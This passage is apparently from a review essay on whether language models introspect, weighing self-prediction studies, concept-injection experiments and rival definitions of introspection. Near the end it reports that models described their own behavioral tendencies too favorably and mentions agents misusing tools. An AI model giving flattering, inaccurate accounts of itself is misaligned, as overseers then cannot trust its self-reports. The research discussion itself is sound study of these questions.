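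Sample size also affects how much weight to give the null results on mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues had between 2,519 and 2,967 disputed problems for each pair of models on MATH, but only 142 to 216 on GSM1K, a set of school problems. The null result on MATH therefore puts a tighter limit on how large an undetected advantage could be.

### Advantages that similarity explains

Song, Hu and Mahowald point out that similarity between models can also produce a self-advantage, so a self-advantage alone doesn't establish privileged self-access. Suppose a Llama model predicts itself with 75% accuracy, a GPT model predicts the Llama model with 60%, and a second Llama, trained in the same way from different random weights, also reaches 75%. The first Llama's self-advantage is 15 points against the GPT model and zero against the second Llama. A researcher who compared the first Llama only with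 the GPT model might wrongly conclude that it has privileged access to itself.

The uplift in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* appeared even when the other models were stronger, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain it. But using a stronger observer does not rule out similarity within a model family, which could still account for the uplift.

When a study doesn't compare a model's self-reports with an observer's predictions, the reports can have explanations other than self-access. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models described their code as insecure. Song, Hu and Mahowald suggest that the models' original training text may already have linked insecure code with descriptions of it as insecure.

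An observer that is very different from the target can make the target appear to have an advantage it lacks, while a nearly identical observer may share the target's private signal and hide a real advantage. One solution is to copy the target and then change only one of the two models. The unchanged model has the same skills and general knowledge but no access to the change. The concept-injection experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* in effect work this way, because the same Claude model without an injection would be an ideal observer.

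Researchers could adapt the experiment in which Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on Claude's answers. The version from before this training would be the observer and would predict the changed model's behavior with Claude's answers in its prompt. If the changed model predicted its new behavior better than the observer did, neither general skill nor a difference between model families could explain the gap.

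### Which models and questions the evidence covers

The main null results come from a varied set of models and questions.

| Study | Models | Training for the task | What they predicted or judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, with GPT-4o as observer | Yes | Giving way to "Are you sure?" |
| Song, Hu and Mahowald | 21 open models, 1.5 to 405 billion parameters | No | English grammar and the next word |
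| Xiao and colleagues | Llama and Qwen models, 7 to 72 billion parameters | Yes, in the main tests | Correctness on exam questions |
| Moran and Whiting | 20 models, including Claude, GPT and Gemini | No | Ability to answer a question |
| *Would this change your answer?* | Two models with 8 billion parameters | Yes | Effects of editing a prompt |
| *Strangers to Themselves* | Nine models from six labs | No, in the main tests | Rates of behavior across situations |

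The evidence on newer frontier models comes mainly from *Strangers to Themselves*, which tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro along with smaller models. The frontier models were better than the smaller ones at predicting how AI assistants behave, but not at identifying which tendencies were their own. The researchers chose the question wording using only the smaller models, which could have put the frontier models at a disadvantage, but they found that choosing it separately for each frontier model would have helped little.

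The result therefore applies to broad tendencies in recent models as people normally use them. It does not show what such models could do after training, because none of the studies in the table trained one of these three models to predict itself and compared it with an equally capable observer trained on the same evidence. The result also does not rule out private information inside larger models. When Ashuach and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as a target, its own hidden states gave a small but significant advantage on two of three sets of disputed factual questions.

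Several null results from different designs are stronger evidence than one, because each design has different weaknesses. Suppose that models have either a large, general self-advantage or none, and that both are equally likely initially. Suppose also that each experiment would miss a real advantage half the time and would correctly find nothing 95% of the time if there were none. One null result makes "none" about 1.9 times as likely as "large and general" (0.95 / 0.50). Four independent null results make it about 13 times as likely (1.9⁴), but the last three would add little if all four experiments shared the same flaw.

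The studies are only partly independent, since several use Llama and Qwen models and most do not let the models reason in writing before they answer. But their main weaknesses differ. Unfamiliar questions could explain the null result on grammar, but not the one in *Would this change your answer?*, where both models had training. GPT-4o may have matched Llama because it is more capable, but that would not explain the small difference in *Strangers to Themselves* when the same model made both sets of predictions.

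The studies also test knowledge of different facts, so their results cannot simply be combined. A model could know which names are familiar to it and still be unable to predict when it will give in to pressure. Together, the null results are strong evidence against a large, general advantage, since most of these designs should have detected one. They are much weaker evidence against a small advantage, or one limited to states that few of the studies tested.

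## Whether the failures count against introspection or only against one definition of it

The null results make a large, general self-advantage unlikely. Whether they also make introspection unlikely depends on how it is defined, and researchers have used at least four definitions. The behavioral definition and a related one based on the computation required both involve comparing a model with an outsider, so a null result bears on them directly. A lightweight definition concerns only a report's accuracy and what caused it, while the metacognitive definition concerns the kind of internal state the report came from.

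### What each definition requires

The behavioral definition can treat a self-advantage either as what introspection is or only as a sign of it. A model without a self-advantage isn't introspecting under the first version, but may still be under the second. The published version of *Looking Inward* is closer to the second, because it uses the comparison with an observer only as a test.

Song and colleagues' computation-based definition makes introspection harder to demonstrate and easier to rule out, because a process fails if even one other method matches the model with as little computation. A model that beats one observer may still fall short, since another such method might match it.

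Many of the observers in the null results may have used too much computation to count against introspection as Song and colleagues define it. The ones in *Would this change your answer?* had trained on thousands of examples of the target's behavior, which takes computation and may also count as the "special knowledge" that the definition does not allow the third party. Song and colleagues don't explain what counts as special knowledge or whether training counts toward the observer's computation. The clearest failures under their definition are those where a probe on the layer-0 encodings of a text predicted labels computed from a model's hidden states as well as the model did. Those probes did almost no computation and learned from no more examples than the model saw.

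Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose the lightweight definition, under which a report need only be accurate and caused by the state it describes. Even this definition excludes much of what models say about themselves. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. It could not have done so, and was probably imitating how people describe their own writing. They do accept Gemini's reports about its temperature setting, because the temperature affected the sentence Gemini wrote, and that sentence affected the report. The definition does not compare a model's report with what an observer could infer.

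The metacognitive definition requires a second-order representation. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey sets four criteria for a model's description of its own state:

1. **Accuracy.** The description is correct.
2. **Grounding.** The description depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
3. **Internality.** The state influences the description inside the model, and not by way of text the model has already written.
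4. **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers something about its state before or while it reports it, and does not just turn the state into words.

Lindsey illustrates the last criterion with a model that researchers have stimulated so that it tends to output "love". When asked what it is thinking about, the model might begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" only because the stimulation made that word likely. The answer would be accurate, but the model would have registered nothing about its state before finishing the sentence.

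Singh and colleagues reduce the requirements to two: privileged access, which roughly matches grounding and internality, and second-order computation, which matches the fourth criterion.

| Definition | What introspection requires | What a null result implies |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral | A self-advantage, or something a self-advantage reveals | No introspection about those facts if it consists in the advantage, otherwise only a lack of evidence |
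| Cost-based | More reliability than any equally cheap process open to a third party | No introspection by that process, if the observer was cheap enough and had no special knowledge |
| Lightweight | An accurate report caused by the state it describes | Nothing directly |
| Metacognitive | A report that comes from a second-order representation | No introspection about those facts if the result shows that privileged access is missing, otherwise nothing directly |

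### Cases that separate the definitions

If a patient learns of a fever by reading a thermometer and reports it, the report meets the lightweight definition of introspection, because the fever caused an accurate report. It doesn't meet the other three definitions, because a nurse could read the same thermometer. Song and colleagues think this shows the lightweight definition is too broad.

Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could reason in an inner monologue hidden from the user, which would make the process look more like human introspection. Song and colleagues reply that hiding the text does not help, because if a model estimates its temperature by writing a sentence and judging it, a third party can prompt the model for a sentence and do the same.

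A model that simulates itself can meet the behavioral definition of introspection without meeting the metacognitive one. In an example from the forum post *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs*, someone asks you to predict whether you would say yes or no to the claim that Lincoln was the 14th US president. You only need to work out whether the claim is true, which you can do without examining your beliefs. A model that predicts its own answers this way will do better than an observer whenever the two would answer differently, so it can have a self-advantage. But Singh and colleagues point out that its prediction comes from an ordinary computation about presidents, not from a representation of that computation.

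Singh and colleagues also describe a rule that outputs the sentence "my activations were altered" whenever the norm of a hidden state, a measure of its size, exceeds a threshold. If tampering usually increases the norm, the rule will detect it reliably. Someone who reads only the prompt cannot do this, so the rule has a self-advantage. It also meets the lightweight definition whenever it is right. But a smoke alarm works in much the same way, and few people would say that it represents anything about itself.

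Song and colleagues anticipate a similar problem. A model might have a shortcut for finding the value of a single neuron, which would satisfy their definition but would not intuitively count as introspection. They suggest excluding internal states that are too low-level.

| Case | Behavioral | Cost-based | Lightweight | Metacognitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient reads a thermometer | No | No | Yes | No |
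| A model simulates its own answer | Yes | Debatable | Debatable | No |
| A rule reports tampering above a threshold | Yes | Yes, unless the state is too low-level | Yes | No |

Self-simulation is a debatable case of introspection under the compute-based definition because asking the model the original question takes about as much computation as asking it to predict its answer. It is also debatable under the lightweight definition because the prediction is about what the model would say, which may or may not count as an internal state.

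A real model that detects injected concepts could be using something like the hypothetical threshold rule. In the experiments on Gemma, the model sometimes detected both a pattern and its opposite, which rules out a simple measurement along one direction. A threshold on the norm remains possible, because adding a large pattern in either direction can increase it. The researchers traced many specialized features, which makes a single threshold unlikely, but a large collection of threshold detectors would raise the same question.

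Singh and colleagues compare ordinary computer programs with reflective ones. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on those descriptions. Every language model uses its hidden states, just as every program uses its memory, so a task can depend on hidden states without requiring introspection. For example, a model that judges whether a film review is positive relies on hidden states that encode sentiment, but nobody would say it is introspecting on them.

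### Modeling oneself without introspecting

Lindsey makes a similar distinction when interpreting the self-prediction experiments. He accepts that models are better at modeling themselves than at modeling other models, but he would call this ability self-modeling, self-knowledge or self-simulation, and reserve "introspection" for access to internal states.

Facts about a model are distinct from its internal states. "If I were asked for a country, I would say Peru" can be a fact about a model even when nobody has asked for a country and no internal state corresponds to the answer. "I am now representing Peru", by contrast, describes an internal state.

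A model can describe its habits without examining the internal states that produce them. *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* compares this to writing dialogue for Spider-Man. A model can have him make brave choices in one scene and describe himself as brave in another, because both come from what the model knows about the character. If a model stores a similar description of the AI assistant it plays, training the model to take risks may change that description. The model will then choose risky options and call itself risk-taking, without having examined how it chooses.

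Singh and colleagues give an even more modest explanation of why models describe their own hidden states better than other models do: they attribute the advantage to how the systems are built. A model already computes with its own hidden states, while another model must first learn how those states correspond to its own. This fits the finding that Llama-3.1-70B became much better at describing the smaller Llama's hidden states once researchers had fitted the correspondence.

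If Lindsey is right to distinguish self-modeling from introspection, a model's advantage in predicting its own answers would not show introspection, and a null result on the same task would not count against it. His claim about self-modeling needs qualifying, because models do not seem to have a general advantage in modeling themselves. The null results on the effects of edits and on broad tendencies are evidence about the limits of self-modeling, but they leave open whether a model can report its current state.

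### Is privileged access necessary?

Singh and colleagues regard privileged access as necessary but not sufficient for introspection. If they are right, a model that lacks privileged access to a fact cannot be introspecting on it in the metacognitive sense, so a null result counts against introspection under that stricter definition as well as the behavioral one.

The argument is valid, but it assumes that the model lacks privileged access, and experiments show only that the model has no advantage in predicting itself. Suppose researchers copy a model and ask the copy to predict the original. At temperature 0, with the same questions, the copy makes the same predictions as the original, so the original has no advantage. But copying a model doesn't change it, so the original keeps any access it had to its own states.

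A defender of the behavioral definition could refuse to count copies of a model as observers. If copies counted, no model could ever qualify as introspective, since anyone with a model's weights can copy it. It is harder to say how different an observer has to be, because a near-identical observer can hide real introspection, while a very different one can make a model seem to introspect when it doesn't.

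The case also raises a problem for Singh and colleagues' definition of privileged access, which requires that the quantity a model reports not be recoverable from the input alone. Under a strict reading, nothing in an undisturbed model meets this requirement, because the hidden states follow from the input and the weights, and a copy of the model can compute them. The requirement makes sense only relative to an observer with limited means. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote about the preferences that Plunkett and colleagues gave to GPT-4o. The model has privileged access to these preferences relative to someone who sees a single conversation, but not relative to someone who can sample many of its choices.

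Philosophers often describe privileged access differently. Aoki and colleagues, following the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, define it as a way of knowing one's own mental states that differs from how others know them, and that people often consider especially secure. A way of knowing can be different without being more secure. For example, a doctor with a good enough brain scanner might one day detect a patient's pain as reliably as the patient does. The patient's knowledge would then be no more secure than the doctor's, though the patient would still have it in a different way. An experiment that compares accuracy can test only whether one way of knowing is more reliable than another.

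In a forum discussion of *Introspection in LLMs*, a post that proposes a definition of introspection, a commenter argued that if two kinds of process are hard to tell apart, that is a limit of our measurements and should not decide what counts as introspection. The post's author agreed that the definition had turned a technical difficulty into a requirement without a principled reason. The same criticism applies to the version of the behavioral definition that equates introspection with beating an observer.

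Higher-order theories of consciousness suggest another way for a model to introspect without an advantage over an outside observer. On the philosopher David Rosenthal's theory, a mental state is conscious when the person has a suitable thought about being in that state, and the thought can be wrong. By analogy, a model could represent itself as confident when the computation behind its answer barely favored that answer over the alternatives. It would then have a second-order representation, but its reports would be no more accurate than an observer's and might be less accurate.

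The choice of definition matters when models are wrong about themselves. Under Lindsey's accuracy criterion, a wrong self-report doesn't demonstrate introspective awareness, though it may still involve a second-order representation. Suppose a model wrongly accepts a word as its own because researchers inserted the matching concept into its hidden states. The same wrong answer could come from mistaken introspection or from a consistency check that involves no representation of the model's own intentions.

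Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models cannot introspect. When a probe on the input does as well as a model on a task, the task could be done without privileged access, but the model may still have used such access to do it. A null result of this kind removes a reason to believe in introspection in either sense, but does not show that introspection is absent.

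### What other evidence could show

These arguments leave introspection possible despite null results, but they provide no evidence for it. If a model's reports are no better than an observer's, someone who claims the model introspects needs another reason to think so. Otherwise one could make the same claim about any system that produces first-person sentences.

*Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* also gives reasons to doubt that training would produce the ability. Models first learn to predict text that other people and systems wrote, and information about a model's own processing would be of little obvious help with this. Later training rewards helpful answers and correct solutions, which usually don't require introspection either. Lindsey suggests how part of the ability could be useful. A model that tracks whether a word was likely, given what it had been about to say, could notice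 when a user has attributed words to it that it didn't write. But the post notes that noticing something odd is still several steps from representing it as a fact about oneself.

The most convincing evidence would be a mechanism for self-monitoring that researchers can separate from the mechanism it monitors. Researchers had a similar dispute about animals. Monkeys and other animals sometimes behave as though they know when they are uncertain, for example by declining a difficult test. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued that such behavior does not require thoughts about thoughts, and Singh and colleagues say that progress came only when researchers combined behavioral and neural evidence. Language models should be easier to study in this way, because researchers can record and change everything a model computes.

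Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test for second-order representation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. They suggest three kinds of evidence that would make it more plausible:

- **It responds to the right range of cases.** A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to different kinds of abnormality.
- **The model uses it.** The state should affect other behavior, for example by making the model hedge its answers.
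- **It differs from its usual cue.** If researchers increase the norm of a hidden state without tampering in the relevant way, or tamper without increasing the norm, the state should follow the tampering.

In concept injection experiments, some models reported an injection when given only a strange prompt. That counts against the claim that they detect injections specifically, but it also complicates Singh and colleagues' objection, because a monitor for abnormal processing should respond to strange prompts too. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a genuine monitor might not identify the source of an abnormality.

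A separate mechanism is not enough for introspection either. Lindsey mentions earlier work on how a Claude model recognizes whether it knows about a person or thing. The mechanism that decides whether a name is familiar appears to be separate from the one that retrieves facts about it. He takes this as an example of self-modeling without introspection, because the model can judge that it knows something without examining what it has retrieved. An introspective mechanism would have to be separable from the process it monitors and still depend on what that process is doing.

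Researchers can study mechanisms of this kind without comparing the model with an observer. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report low-level signals in their own hidden states. The researchers chose this task because they could check which parts of the model caused the reports. They found that components involved in detecting anomalies also helped report signals that had arisen within the model. Yet they state that their results are not evidence for or against privileged access in models without fine-tuning. They suggest testing for it by training a different model to predict the original model's responses.

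### Self-knowledge without special access

Some philosophers think people don't know their own minds by inspecting them. Carruthers argues that we work out what we think and want with the same kind of inference we use on other people. Alex Byrne holds that we answer many questions about our minds by looking at the world. To find out whether you believe it is raining, you consider whether it is raining.

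The Lincoln example closely resembles Byrne's procedure, since you find out what you would say about Lincoln by thinking about Lincoln. Someone who accepts Byrne's account of human self-knowledge has less reason to dismiss self-simulation as a trick, even though it involves no second-order inspection. Self-simulation may also give a model an advantage over an observer, but the advantage would come from having a particular set of beliefs, not from a special faculty for examining them.

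If Carruthers is right about people, there is even less reason to expect a self-advantage. A model that reads its own output and infers how it works would be doing roughly what people do, and another model with the same output might do it just as well. Comșa and Shanahan place their definition in this tradition but take no position on human introspection. Singh and colleagues also recognize the tradition, but they criticize the stronger claim that models have a dedicated ability to inspect their hidden states. They say the inferential kind of introspection is easier to achieve.

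A model that infers facts about itself still has to get them right, so the accuracy of its self-predictions matters here even if the comparison with an observer does not. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models' predictions of their own tendencies from a description barely tracked their behavior. This counts against reliable self-knowledge about those tendencies on any of the four definitions.

Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, rejects the lightweight account for three reasons. The first is that a language model lacks a lasting subject that could introspect. A written record, which the system rereads each time, connects one step of a conversation to the next, and she argues that this is not the kind of psychological continuity that makes someone the same person over time. She considers the reply that a subject might exist during a single forward pass. Her first objection does not depend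 on the null results, because it would apply equally to a model that predicted itself perfectly.

Her second reason is closer to the idea of privileged access. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker observed that a person who feels hunger in the usual way cannot wonder, "Someone is hungry all right, but is it me?" A model that judges its temperature from a sentence can be wrong about whose temperature it is judging, because another system might have written the sentence. Comșa and Shanahan see a related difficulty, since any model can take over another's conversation and continue as if it had been there from the start, so they had Gemini write the sentence and judge it in one response. This makes a mix-up less likely in practice, but another model could still read the sentence and make the same judgment.

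Private information about an internal state may not be enough for a model to identify that state as its own. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, Qwen often attributed an injection to another model as readily as to itself. This differs slightly from the error Shoemaker described, which is to mistake someone else's state for one's own, and a tendency to say "yes" may explain it. But the result suggests that an internal change can affect a model without the model recognizing the change as its own.

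Finally, *Missing the Subject* argues that the account makes introspection too common. Zakharova considers the lightweight definition alongside a similar one by the philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, who require a system to represent its current mental states in a way it can use to control its behavior. She imagines a heating system whose thermostats monitor each room, adjust the temperature and send updates to the owner's phone. The system monitors, regulates and reports its own states, but it does not introspect. Kammerer and Frankish could answer that a thermostat has no mental states, but she replies that a system with mental states could use the same mechanism.

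Defenders of a lightweight definition may not mind including simple systems, since Comșa and Shanahan describe their example as minimal. The heating system is a better argument against drawing large conclusions from such a definition than against the definition itself. If a thermostat or a threshold rule nearly meets the definition, we can infer little about a system's other abilities from the fact that it does too.

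### Does asking the model add anything?

A developer can set most of this dispute aside. Song and colleagues argue that introspection is valuable in practice because it would let people do without external evaluators. So if a model shows no advantage over an observer the developer could use, that result matters however introspection is defined.

An exact copy of the model defeats the behavioral definition, but this does not matter to a developer, who can learn as much by questioning the copy as by questioning the original. Similarly, a second-order representation helps someone questioning the model only if it makes the answers more accurate. A simple threshold rule that detects tampering would be useful even if it does not count as introspection.

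A target's answers can add information even when an observer predicts the target's behavior equally well. Suppose the two answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions about that behavior and each gets 750 right, so the self-advantage is zero. Both are right on 600 questions, both are wrong on 100, and they disagree on the other 300. When they agree, they are right in 600 of 700 cases, or about 86%, and when they disagree, each is right half the time, so a developer who asks both knows which predictions to trust more.

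The practical test is whether adding the target's answer to an observer's prediction improves it more than adding another outside model's answer, since a second observer might help just as much. Most of the studies did not test this. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* came close by giving a predictor an explanation from either the target or a model from another family, and the target's explanations helped slightly more.

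Asking the target about itself is more convenient than training an outside model on thousands of examples to predict it equally well. But when the question is about a short answer, the developer can usually run the target on the prompt instead. Predictions are most useful when running the test would be slow, expensive or dangerous, such as a test of how often an AI agent misuses a tool over hundreds of tasks. *Strangers to Themselves* found almost no self-advantage for broad tendencies like this, and models described themselves too favorably. For such questions, the evidence so far gives a developer little reason to prefer the model's own answer to an outside model's.
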